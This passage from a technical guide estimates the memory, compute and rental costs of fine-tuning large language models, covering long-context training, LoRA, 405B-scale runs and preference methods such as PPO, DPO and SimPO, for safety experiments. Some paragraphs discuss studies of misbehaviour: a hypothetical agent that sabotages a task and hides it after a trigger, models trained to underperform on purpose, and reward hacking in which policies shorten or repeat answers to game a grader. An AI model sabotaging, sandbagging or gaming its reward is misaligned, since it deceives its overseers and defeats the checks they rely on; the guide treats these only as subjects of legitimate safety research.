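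Computation per token rises with sequence length because attention compares each token with all earlier ones. The estimate of six operations per parameter per token omits this work, so *MegaTrain* (2026) adds 12 × layers × hidden size × s² operations per example, where s is the example's length in tokens. Skipping comparisons with later tokens roughly halves the added term. With that reduction, attention in Llama-3.1-8B adds about 7% to the rest of the computation at 4,096 tokens, 53% at 32,768, and more than 200% at 131,072.

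Systems published in 2026 have moved the limits further:

| System | Model | GPUs | Longest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bekman and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 H100 | 500,000 |
| Ghadia, Abraham and colleagues (2026), in *Untied Ulysses* | Llama 3 8B | 8 H100s | 5 million |
| Ghadia and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 16 H100s | 4 million |
| Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of the Memory Barrier* | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 H200 | 4 million |

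Ghadia and colleagues refine Ulysses by processing a few attention heads at a time and reusing the same memory for the next few. For Qwen3-32B, this cuts the attention block's temporary memory by 87.5%. At the speeds they report and $3 per GPU-hour, training a 32B model costs about $1.50 per million tokens with ordinary Ulysses on 128,000-token examples, and about $28 per million tokens with the new method on 4-million-token examples.

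Li and colleagues process each example in chunks of a few thousand tokens, so only the stored keys and values grow with the example's length, and these are moved to main memory. With exact attention, one step at 256,000 tokens took 16 minutes. Time nearly quadruples each time the length doubles, so a step at 4 million tokens would take more than two days. Their sparse attention is much faster, but it uses only a selection of earlier tokens. *Long-Context Fine-Tuning with Limited VRAM* (2026) also uses sparse attention, on a 16 GB card where ordinary training failed at 4,096 tokens. The new method reached 32,768 tokens by attending to 4.4% of the earlier text. A safety experiment that depends on a detail far back in the context should use exact attention, since a sparse method might skip that detail during training.

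### What LoRA saves on long examples

LoRA does little to reduce activation memory. Gradients still pass through the frozen layers, whose nonlinear steps need their stored inputs. The adapters need stored inputs too: the gradient for A depends on the same x that full fine-tuning would use for the gradient of W. Li and colleagues make the same point about parameter-efficient methods in general. For Llama-3.1-8B and one example of 32,768 tokens, the totals are:

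| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 32 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without activations | 128 GB | 17.5 GB | 7.3 |
| With all activations and logits | 308 GB | 197 GB | 1.6 |
| With recomputation and a fused loss | 141 GB | 31 GB | 4.6 |

LoRA alone would still need three H100s' worth of memory. With recomputation and a fused loss, the run fits on one H100 with memory left over, even without QLoRA, which would save about 10 GB.

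### Packing and truncation

Packing joins several examples into one long sequence so that the GPU does not spend time on padding. If traces average 8,000 tokens and the software pads each to 32,768, about three-quarters of the positions are padding. In a packed sequence, attention has to stop at the border between examples. A full attention mask, which marks the tokens each token may attend to, would take 29 GiB at 125,000 tokens, so the software instead uses each token's position within its own example, which takes 0.2 MiB. Bekman and colleagues found that in 2025 one of the attention implementations in Hugging Face's popular library ignored these positions, so each example could attend to the ones packed before it. In a study that mixes harmful and harmless examples, this error would put harmful text into the context of harmless ones.

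Truncation cuts every example at a fixed length, which saves memory and time but changes what the model learns from. When Muennighoff and colleagues lowered the limit from 32,768 to 4,096 tokens, the lower limit truncated 74% of the traces. The score on AIME 2024 fell from 50% to 30%, and the model's own reasoning got longer. A likely reason is that truncated traces have no answer, so the model has few examples of finished reasoning to learn from.

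Milder cuts do less damage. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) reports similar accuracy and output length with limits of 16,384 and 32,768 tokens, perhaps because few traces exceeded the lower limit. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) dropped the middle of each trace and kept the beginning and end, which produced a higher average score than training on full traces. These results suggest that removing the ending does more harm than shortening the trace. Traces can also be summarized instead of cut. Earlier work cited by Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, found that compressed traces usually beat truncated ones of the same length, although full traces gave the highest accuracy.

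### Agent transcripts

The model writes nearly all of a reasoning trace, so the loss covers nearly all of it. An agent transcript alternates between the model's actions and the output of its tools, such as files, web pages and test logs. The tool output has to stay in the context because the next action depends on it, but the training software usually masks it from the loss. Otherwise the model would learn to generate tool output and might invent it instead of calling a tool. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a typical set-up, with the loss on the assistant's reasoning, responses and tool calls, and maximum lengths of 65,536 and 262,144 tokens.

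Masking the tokens the model didn't write saves very little computation. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens of a 60,000-token transcript, all 60,000 still have to go through the forward and backward passes, because later tokens attend to the tool output. That is six tokens processed for each one the model learns from. For Llama-3.1-8B with recomputation, the saved layer inputs take 15.7 GB with or without masking. Only the logits can shrink, from 30.8 GB to 5.1 GB per copy, if the software skips the masked positions.

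Training agents that reason before each action can cost even more. Many chat formats delete the reasoning from earlier turns, so a single transcript cannot match what the model would see at every turn in use. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes splitting each conversation into as many as five examples and applying the loss only to the last assistant turn in each. Every example repeats the earlier context. The run used packed sequences of 131,072 tokens on 128 H200s, which would cost about $880 an hour at the November index price.

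Truncating the reasoning in a transcript can hurt performance more than removing it entirely. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) compared four versions of the same training data on WebArena, a test of tasks on simulated websites. The agent succeeded on 41.5% of tasks after training with full reasoning and 33.6% after training with none. Cutting off each block of reasoning at 500 characters lowered success to 31.0%, and cutting it off at 250 lowered it to 26.8%, probably because the model learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

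These studies measured ability, so their relevance to safety experiments is an inference. Suppose a researcher trains a model on transcripts in which an agent sabotages a task at step 40 and then hides it. Cutting the end of each transcript removes the sabotage and leaves 39 ordinary steps. The trained model then looks safe, and a detector or safety method tested on it appears to work only because the model never learned the sabotage. Cutting the beginning may remove the instruction that triggers the sabotage, so the model learns to do it without the trigger. If harmful transcripts are longer than harmless ones, the same length limit also damages the harmful ones more.

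A limit that no example exceeds is safer. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) used 49,152 tokens for traces of up to about 42,000. If that costs too much, the researcher can drop whole examples by the same rule in every group and report how many were dropped. Shorter transcripts may be enough. *ZGCM-1* found that moderate-length examples brought out agent behaviour at 256,000 tokens, though earlier training had already prepared that model for that length.

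Complete traces can also distort a result if another model wrote them. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming solutions from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Its score on OJBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 18.8% to 8.7%. They attribute the drop to the difference in style between the two models, and scores rose when Qwen3-8B wrote the connecting phrases itself. A researcher training a model to underperform could mistake this damage for deliberate underperformance. Training a second copy on honest traces from the same teacher would show how much of the drop comes from learning from another model's writing.

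## Training every parameter of a 405B model: Tülu 3

At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B needs 6,480 GB, enough to fill the memory of 81 H100s before counting activations. Few groups have attempted it. The best-documented case is Tülu 3 405B from Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes its models, training data and code. Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) describes the run, and its *Tulu3 Reproduction* lists launch commands for the whole model family.

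### Three stages on 256 GPUs

Ai2 started from Meta's base model, which continues text but has had no training as an assistant. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning and the second was DPO. The third was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. Ai2 ran the same three stages at three model sizes:

| Stage | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
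| Supervised fine-tuning | 64 GPUs | 64 GPUs | 256 GPUs |
| DPO | 8 GPUs | 64 GPUs | 256 GPUs |
| RLVR | 7 training, 1 generating | 40 training, 4 generating | 240 training, 16 generating |

The commands mention H100s only for the smallest model, and the calculations below assume H100s throughout.

The 16 generating GPUs held a second copy of the weights. At 810 GB, that copy is too large for one node, so Ai2 spread it over two. Each step took about 550 seconds to generate rollouts, 25 seconds to send the new weights to the generating GPUs, and 1,500 seconds to train. If generation and training take turns, a step lasts 2,075 seconds:

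256 × 2,075/3,600 = 148 GPU-hours, or $443

If the software generates the next batch during training, the step lasts about 1,525 seconds and costs $325.

Generation took little of this total because the responses were short, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. It used 16 GPUs for 550 seconds, or 2.4 GPU-hours, while training used 100 GPU-hours.

The launch command specifies 400,000 rollouts and 232 training GPUs, slightly fewer than the 240 in Ai2's description. Each GPU handles 8 rollouts per step, or 1,856 across all of them, so 400,000 rollouts take about 216 steps, at a total cost of $70,000 to $95,000. Ai2 ran out of computing time and released the last saved version, although the model's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was still rising.

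### Why 81 GPUs are too few

Ai2 used ZeRO stage 3, which shards the 6,480 GB but nothing else in memory. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a hidden size of 16,384. For 4,096 tokens per GPU, which is one DPO pair at Ai2's limit of 2,048 tokens per response, each GPU also needs:

| Item | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|
| Saved inputs of 126 layers, with recomputation | 16.9 GB |
| Working memory for one layer | 2.3 GB |
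| Two copies of the logits | 4.2 GB |
| Full weights of two layers, one in use and one arriving | 12.9 GB |
| Total | 36.3 GB |

An 80 GB card then has 43.7 GB left for its share of the 6,480 GB, so the run needs at least 149 GPUs, or 19 nodes. Even 19 nodes leave almost no room for memory fragmentation or communication buffers. Each GPU would need 87 GB in a 128-GPU run, which doesn't fit, and 62 GB in a 256-GPU run, which leaves a comfortable margin. Reinforcement learning adds a frozen reference copy of the model and a value model, which Ai2 kept at 8B to save computation. Spread over 240 GPUs, these two models add about 4 GB per GPU.

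MLCommons, an industry group that runs hardware benchmarks, is even more cautious, treating 64 GPUs as a reasonable minimum for training a 70B model and 512 for a 405B model.

### Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism

Under data parallelism such as ZeRO, every GPU needs at least one example of its own, so a larger cluster can force a larger batch. Ai2 used 128 pairs per update for DPO at 8B and 70B, but the 405B run used 256 GPUs and therefore 256 pairs, the smallest batch possible. Anyone comparing model sizes would have to account for this difference or raise the batch size of the smaller models too.

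The speed of ZeRO stage 3 also depends on the network. Each round of examples moves three times the 810 GB of weights, or 2.4 TB, through each node's network connections, which together carry about 400 GB per second. This takes at least six seconds. Computing 4,096 tokens on each GPU takes about 25 seconds, so the software can do most of the transfer during the computation. At 1,000 tokens per GPU, the computation and the transfer each take about six seconds.

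Ai2's reinforcement learning may have been slow partly because its training examples were short. Each GPU went through its 8 rollouts four times, processing one at a time, so it completed 32 rounds in 1,500 seconds, or 47 seconds per round. Even if every prompt and response had reached its maximum length, the training phase would have run at only 16% of the GPUs' peak speed. The 40% assumed for supervised runs is far too high for reinforcement learning of this kind.

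**Tensor parallelism** splits each weight matrix across several GPUs so that they can share an example. Each GPU computes part of a layer's output, and the GPUs then sum their parts, twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. For 4,096 tokens, each of these 504 exchanges covers 134 MB. With eight GPUs, the computation takes 3.1 seconds. The exchanges add about 0.3 seconds over the links inside a node but would add 2.4 seconds over the network, so tensor parallelism usually stays within a node.

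**Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of GPUs a block of consecutive layers. The groups pass on only the 134 MB of activations at the border between blocks, so this method works well across nodes. The drawback is waiting: later groups have nothing to do until the first examples reach them. With p groups and m small batches per update, the idle share of the time is

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

For eight groups, that is 47% with 8 small batches and 10% with 64.

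*DataStates-LLM* (2026) notes that large runs combine these methods with ZeRO or FSDP. NVIDIA's *Performance*, a list of measured training speeds, includes a pretraining set-up for Llama 3.1 405B that splits each matrix across 8 GPUs, the layers into 8 groups and each text into 2 halves. One copy of the model therefore occupies 128 GPUs (8 × 8 × 2), and 1,024 GPUs hold eight copies.

Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes training a smaller model without the fast network, across data centres connected by the ordinary internet, using an optimizer that reduces communication between sites. The company also trained the model on a conventional cluster to check the method. Training across sites could make scattered GPUs useful, but in a data-parallel design each site still has to hold a whole copy of the model, which at 405B means about 19 nodes per site.

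### Failures and checkpoints

The GPUs in such a run synchronize at every step, so a single failure stops the whole run. MLCommons cites Meta's pretraining of Llama 3, in which about 16,000 GPUs had 419 failures in 54 days. If the failure rate is proportional to the number of GPUs, a 256-GPU run would average one failure every eight days.

The problems Ai2 reported came from software. NCCL, the library that moves data between GPUs, sometimes timed out or lost synchronization, so the team had to watch the runs closely. They switched off NCCL's monitoring to avoid some of the timeouts. Sending new weights to the GPUs running vLLM, the generation software, worked only after vLLM's developers suggested a fix. At 70B, splitting the generating model over eight GPUs failed "for some strange reason", so Ai2 used four. A group trying this for the first time will probably spend several paid hours on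 such problems.

To recover from a failure, a run needs checkpoints, which are saved copies of everything required to continue training. MLCommons gives these sizes:

| Model | Full checkpoint | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 105 GB | 13.1 |
| 70B | 912 GB | 13.0 |
| 405B | 5.29 TB | 13.1 |
| 1T | 15 TB | 15.0 |

Most of each checkpoint is optimizer state. A checkpoint stores about 14 of the 16 bytes per parameter, because the next step computes new gradients and the old ones don't need saving. At the storage price given earlier, one 405B checkpoint costs about $400 a month. Ai2's command for supervised fine-tuning of the 70B model keeps the last 20 checkpoints, or 18 TB, which would cost about $1,400 a month. A finished 405B model without optimizer state takes 810 GB and costs about $60 a month.

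Saving a 405B checkpoint takes nine minutes and costs $113 in idle GPUs if the storage accepts 10 GB per second and training stops during the write. MLCommons recommends about 20 checkpoints between expected failures, so that each failure destroys at most 5% of the progress. For 256 GPUs, that means one checkpoint every ten hours. Ai2's reinforcement learning command comes close to this by saving the model every 25 steps, or every 11 to 14 hours. A crash just before a save would still waste $8,000 to $11,000.

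### Supervised training at 70B and 405B

For supervised training, the GPU-hours follow from the operation count introduced at the start:

GPU-hours = 6 × N × D / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and peak speed is in operations per second. With full recomputation of activations, the 6 becomes 8.

Ai2 collected 939,344 prompts for the Tülu 3 recipes, and its supervised commands make two passes over the training set. If an example averages 700 tokens, D is 939,344 × 700 × 2, or 1.3 billion. At 40% utilization with recomputation, the 70B model needs:

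8 × 70 billion × 1.3 billion / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = about 510 GPU-hours

| | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 510 | 2,960 |
| Cost at $3 per GPU-hour | $1,530 | $8,900 |
| Time on Ai2's cluster | 8 hours on 64 GPUs | 12 hours on 256 GPUs |

Even at 405B, the supervised stage would cost about a tenth as much as the planned reinforcement learning. DPO also runs the reference model over each pair, so at the same average length, every 100,000 pairs would add about $1,200 at 405B.

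The 70B model can be trained on far fewer GPUs than Ai2 used. With two nodes, each GPU has 10 GB left after the weights, gradients and optimizer state, which is barely enough for 2,048 tokens. Training at 4,096 tokens needs about 14 GB of remaining memory per GPU, so the smallest comfortable cluster is three nodes, at $72 an hour. An 8-bit optimizer reduces that to two nodes.

NVIDIA measured 1,638 tokens per second per GPU for full fine-tuning of Llama 3 70B on 32 H100s. At that rate, the example would take 223 GPU-hours and cost $670. Most of the difference from the estimate is because NVIDIA's run used 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed of 16-bit.

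### Hermes 4

Nous Research trained the Hermes 4 models on about 5 million examples, mostly synthetic and many with long reasoning traces. According to *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the 70B and 405B models started from Llama 3.1 and the 14B model from Qwen3. Each model's supervised training run used 192 B200s and processed 56 billion tokens, about 40 times as many as in the Tülu example. The costs below use the late-November index price of $9.52.

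| Model | B200-hours | Time on 192 GPUs | Cost | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 4,454 | 23 hours | $42,000 | 13% |
| 70B | 12,864 | 2.8 days | $122,000 | 23% |
| 405B | 71,616 | 15.5 days | $682,000 | 23% |

The last column divides 6ND by the number of operations the GPUs could have done at their 16-bit peak. By the same measure, the H100 estimates above assume 30%, because a quarter of the work is recomputation, which 6ND leaves out. A cautious budget for a large supervised run would therefore add about a third to those estimates. The low figure for the 14B model shows that training a small model on a large cluster can waste much of the hardware.

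### A small experiment on a large model

Most safety experiments use much less data than Tülu or Hermes. Full fine-tuning of the 405B model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens, takes 22.5 GPU-hours, which cost $68. A cluster of 256 GPUs would finish in about five minutes, but it costs $768 an hour. If downloading the weights, fixing one crash, saving the result and testing it take four hours, the bill is about $3,100, nearly all of it for time when the GPUs aren't training.

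LoRA needs a much smaller cluster. In an earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Performance*, LoRA on Llama 3 405B ran on four nodes (32 H100s) at 496 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, the same experiment would take 11 minutes, and four hours on those nodes would cost $384.

### What safety researchers have done at this scale

Full fine-tuning at 405B has so far contributed to safety research mainly through general-purpose models. Ai2 included safety benchmarks in its evaluation of Tülu 3 and reported that the model's lead over DeepSeek V3 was clearest with those included. Teknium and colleagues tested Hermes 4 on alignment benchmarks. These evaluations of finished models don't isolate the effect of a single safety-relevant change, which would take at least a second training run without that change. Cost already limited Ai2's search for good training settings, and it relied on the rule that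 larger models need lower learning rates.

Controlled safety studies need many runs, and researchers have mostly done them with adapters. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares fine-tuning methods on four models, five datasets and four LoRA settings, for a total of 80 runs per method, all on a single rented A100. If each run were instead a full fine-tune of a 405B model and took one hour on Ai2's cluster, the 80 runs would cost $61,000 per method.

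Several papers give cost as a reason for their choice of method. *SaLoRA* (2025), which tries to preserve a model's refusals during fine-tuning, says that full fine-tuning takes a lot of computation because it trains so many parameters, and that repairing a model's safety afterwards with reinforcement learning would take huge resources. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) includes full fine-tuning, but uses supervised training rather than reinforcement learning on the grounds that it is simpler and cheaper, with no reward model to run. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) presents LoRA as a cost-efficient way to add safety training and compares it with full fine-tuning, using 4,000 jailbreak examples.

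Cost is a decisive argument against full fine-tuning at 405B but a much weaker one for small models. Full fine-tuning of Llama-2-chat-7B, one of the models in *SaLoRA*, fits on two H100s, which together rent for $6 an hour. A group that can rent a second GPU could therefore run at least one full fine-tuning control.

Using a smaller model raises a separate problem because the best training recipe can change with size. Ai2 found that its 405B model did better with only mathematics problems in the RLVR stage, while its smaller models benefited from a more varied mix. Hermes 4 14B reached its length limit before finishing its reasoning on 60% of the problems in a programming test, and it needed extra training to stop before the limit. Teknium and colleagues judged that training unnecessary for the 70B and 405B models. But the 14B model came from a different model family, so size may not be the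 cause of the difference.

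## Preference tuning an 8B model with PPO, DPO and SimPO

Ai2 used DPO, one of several ways to train on preferences, for the preference stage of Tülu 3. Depending on the method, preference tuning an 8B model takes 128 to 288 GB of memory, not counting activations. The examples below use Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response chosen using GPT-4's ratings.

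### How each method learns from preferences

**PPO** (proximal policy optimization) is the standard method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researcher first trains a reward model R on the pairs, with the loss

−log σ(R(y_w) − R(y_l))

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The policy, which is the model being trained, then generates a new response to each prompt, and the reward model scores it.

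Two more models take part. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference, keeps the policy from drifting too far: each token costs the policy β log(π / π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to that token. A value model, or critic, predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. The advantage A of a token is the reward that actually followed minus this prediction. The policy's loss for each token is

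−min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. With ε = 0.2, the policy gains nothing by raising the probability of a good token more than 20% on one batch. The value model trains alongside the policy, on the squared error of its predictions.

**GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) drops the value model. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the advantage of response i is

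A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, GRPO assigns them advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the score. If all the responses in a group have the same score, their advantages are zero and the group provides no reward signal for training the policy.

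**DPO** trains directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Its loss is

−log σ(β log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)))

where π(y) is the probability of the whole response. At the start, the policy and the reference agree, both ratios are 1, and the loss is 0.69 for every pair.

**SimPO** (simple preference optimization) removes the reference as well. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found a mismatch between DPO's loss and the way a model generates text. Among the training pairs that DPO's own measure ranked correctly, the model still gave the preferred response a lower average log-probability per token in almost half. SimPO trains on that average directly:

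−log σ(β log π(y_w) / |y_w| − β log π(y_l) / |y_l| − γ)

where |y| is a response's length in tokens and γ is a margin by which the preferred response has to win.

**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimization) also works without a reference model. Its loss is the supervised loss on the preferred response plus a term that compares the odds p/(1 − p) of the two responses, where p is the average probability per token. It can start from a base model, without a separate supervised stage.

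### Memory under full fine-tuning

A model being trained takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and a frozen one takes 2. The table assumes every model has 8B parameters and leaves out activations and generation. The last column gives the arithmetic operations per parameter for each token processed, which is 2 for a forward pass and 6 for a forward and backward pass.

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Bytes per parameter | Memory at 8B | Operations |
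|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value | reference, reward | 36 | 288 GB | 20 |
| GRPO, reward model | policy | reference, reward | 20 | 160 GB | 12 |
| GRPO, program as grader, no reference | policy | none | 16 | 128 GB | 8 |
| DPO | policy | reference | 18 | 144 GB | 8 |
| DPO, stored reference probabilities | policy | none | 16 | 128 GB | 6 |
| SimPO or ORPO | policy | none | 16 | 128 GB | 6 |

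For PPO and GRPO, a separate generation engine adds 16 GB of weights. The KV cache for Llama 3 8B takes another 131 kB per token, or 17 GB for 64 rollouts of 2,048 tokens. Together they bring PPO's total to 321 GB, just over the capacity of four H100s, so in practice PPO needs a full node at $24 an hour.

DPO fits on two H100s with 8 GB left on each. One pair of 2,048-token sequences uses about 6 GB of that, even with activation recomputation, because the loss is computed from both responses together. *TeleBoost* (2026), a framework for training video models, avoids holding both sets of activations at the same time by running a separate backward pass for each response. DPO's gradient has the same form for text, so the method should work for text too.

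DPO needs only one probability per response from the reference model, so storing them in advance takes only about half a megabyte for all of UltraFeedback. This also saves computation when training makes several passes over the data, because the reference model runs on each response only once.

The three methods differ more in cost than in memory. If a prompt and response together average 500 tokens and the GPUs run at 40% of peak speed with recomputation, one pass over UltraFeedback costs about $10 with DPO and $8 with SimPO. PPO with one response per prompt costs about $12, excluding generation. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on a training library of the same name, reports that generation took 80% of the training time for a 7B model. In another group's runs from that year, it took over 95%. These shares would put the total cost of PPO between $60 and $240. Faster generation software would lower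 that total.

### Memory with LoRA

Under LoRA, memory depends mainly on how many copies of the frozen weights a method holds. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, worked out how PPO's four models can share them. The policy doubles as the reference, as in DPO, and if the value model starts as a copy of the reward model, switching off its adapter gives back the reward model. Their Hydra-PPO goes further and puts all four roles on one base model with two output layers, one for text and one for scores. At rank 32, the 8B model needs:

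| Method | Copies of the base | Adapters | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, four separate models | 4 | 2 | 67 GB |
| PPO, adapters switched off when needed | 2 | 2 | 35 GB |
| Hydra-PPO | 1 | 2 | 19 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | 2 | 1 | 34 GB |
| DPO, SimPO or ORPO | 1 | 1 | 17 GB |

With LoRA, SimPO no longer uses less memory than DPO, and PPO fits on a single H100. PPO still fits alongside a generation engine if the models in each of the two pairs share weights.

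Hydra-PPO doesn't suit safety research on an existing chat model, because the researcher must first retrain the starting model to produce both text and scores. It also didn't consistently beat LoRA-PPO. With Llama 7B, Hydra-PPO won 55.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and LoRA-PPO won 50.7%, but with the smaller OPT-1.3B, Hydra-PPO won 52.3% and LoRA-PPO won 56.6%.

### Measured memory

Early measurements agree well with these counts. Santacroce and colleagues ran LoRA-PPO on Llama 7B with four separate models, whose frozen weights should take 54 GB on each GPU. They measured 53 GB for the models and 68 GB in total. Sharing weights saved about 20%, which is one 13.5 GB copy out of 68 GB. Sharing weights in both pairs of models should save twice that. They estimated 220 GB per GPU for full PPO by scaling up from a smaller model, because the real run didn't fit in memory.

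For Llama 3 8B on eight H100s, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO used about 10% less memory per GPU than an ordinary DPO implementation and took about 20% less time. The estimated memory saving in the table is 11%. With recomputation, SimPO takes 8 operations and DPO takes 10, so SimPO takes 20% fewer.

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much freezing the value model saves. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics using eight A100s and verl, a widely used reinforcement learning library. Freezing the value model should save 14 bytes per parameter, or 7.0 GB per GPU, but peak memory fell by 9.4 GB, from 32.4 to 23.0 GB, presumably because a frozen model also needs no activations for a backward pass. GPU-hours fell from 388 to 281. GRPO saves slightly more because it has no value model. *What Broke & Why* puts GRPO's saving at close to half of the run's memory,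 and the table gives 44% for a run with a reward model and a reference model.

In real runs, temporary memory can be far larger than the models. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a peak of 88.9 GiB (95 GB) per GPU for GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with eight H200s. The weights, gradients and optimizer state would take only 15 to 19 GB. The rest is presumably activations, logits and the KV cache, for which generation software often reserves a large block in advance. A measured peak therefore depends on the settings, and a run could use less. On GPUs that alternate between generation and training, the temporary items are not all in memory at once. *RPEG* (2026) counts peak memory as the permanent state plus the largest single temporary item.

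Comparisons between methods can mislead for the same reason. In the small-scale experiments of *OR Else* (2026), GRPO used about 4 GB and PPO 5.5 to 6 GB. According to the paper, the gap came from moving the reward model to main memory and limiting responses to 64 tokens instead of 128. Memory estimates also depend on the number format. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) estimates 69.4 GiB for full GRPO training of a 4B model, or 16 bytes per parameter. Its LoRA estimate of 18.6 GiB is about twice what this section's method gives, probably because it assumes 32-bit frozen weights.

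*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) used four 80 GB A100s to run PPO and GRPO on models of 3B to 8B. The runs scored final outcomes, so they needed no reward model, which lowers PPO's memory total at 8B to 272 GB. That leaves only 48 GB free across the four GPUs, so the runs probably also saved memory in other ways, for example by training in 16 bits.

### Whether the cheaper methods give the same model

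*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is still the most careful comparison of the two methods. Ivison's team and Meng's team both trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, but they started from different models and used different tests, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Average score, Ivison and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, Meng and colleagues |
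|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 61.3 | 6.2% |
| ORPO | – | 12.2% |
| DPO | 64.1 | 18.2% |
| SimPO | – | 22.0% |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 64.9 | – |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 65.8 | – |

PPO scores slightly higher than DPO but needs twice the memory. Using the 70B reward model adds 0.9 points and raises total memory from 288 to 412 GB. SimPO's lead over DPO is larger, but AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model to judge chat responses. The training labels also came from GPT-4, so the test may partly measure how well a model has learned GPT-4's preferences.

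Ivison and colleagues also trained a 13B model with PPO and DPO on five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average and 2.3 points higher on safety, which they measured by toxic output and by refusals of harmful and harmless requests. Nearly all the safety gain came from one dataset, a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare models. Training on it lowered safety from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the methods' safety scores differed by at most 0.7 points. PPO scored an average of 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness.

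A study of the damage that bad preference data does to a model would therefore have found twice as much with DPO as with PPO. With harmless data, it might have found no difference.

LoRA can also change the result of DPO. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on safety examples alone. The paper gives these results:

| Model | Successful jailbreaks, WildJailbreak | MMLU |
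|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.3% | 54.5% |
| DPO, full fine-tuning | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| DPO, LoRA | 11.2% | 54.4% |

MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The fully fine-tuned model's score of 11.8% suggests that it often failed to answer, and the researchers did see models trained this way refuse harmless requests. A researcher using only LoRA would have missed this side effect and underestimated the gain in safety.

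*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO and PPO in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few rollouts, because the value model reduces noise in the gradient. But the value model's errors also bias the gradient, and larger batches don't remove that bias. On mathematics with a 3B model, GRPO caught up with or overtook PPO at 256 to 1,024 rollouts per update, depending on how heavily PPO relied on the value model's predictions. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, it caught up at 2,048. Programs graded the outputs in those runs, so the batch sizes at which GRPO catches up may differ with a learned reward model.

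### What a DPO experiment leaves out

DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, while PPO and GRPO train on new responses that the model generates during training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) states that DPO's main limitation is that it cannot directly explore beyond the preference dataset. An RLHF finding obtained with DPO may therefore not hold for PPO, particularly if it concerns behaviour that the model has to discover during training.

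Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task well, is the clearest example. Li and colleagues rewarded a policy with the raw score of a frozen value model, which slightly favoured short responses. Within 100 steps, responses became 73% shorter and accuracy fell by 17 points, while the reward rose far above the true accuracy. Santacroce and colleagues found that PPO models learned to repeat their answers. In both cases the policy produced a new kind of response, the grader scored it too highly, and the next update made it more common. DPO has no such loop, although a DPO model can still learn bad habits from its pairs. A study that finds no reward hacking under DPO is therefore weak evidence about whether PPO would produce it.

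Generating the pairs with the starting model narrows the gap. Meng and colleagues did this in half of their experiments, sampling five responses per prompt and pairing the best with the worst. The pairs still go out of date as training changes the model. Iterative DPO generates and ranks new responses every round, and it usually beats ordinary DPO.

Fresh responses may not be the whole reason. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) found in controlled experiments that the separate preference model used to rank the new pairs is a key factor. PPO differs from DPO in both respects, so comparing their results alone doesn't show which one caused a difference. Running DPO on new pairs ranked by PPO's reward model would help separate the two effects.

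SimPO and ORPO differ from PPO more than DPO does, because they also lack the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with well-chosen settings, but warn that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss while its output gets worse.

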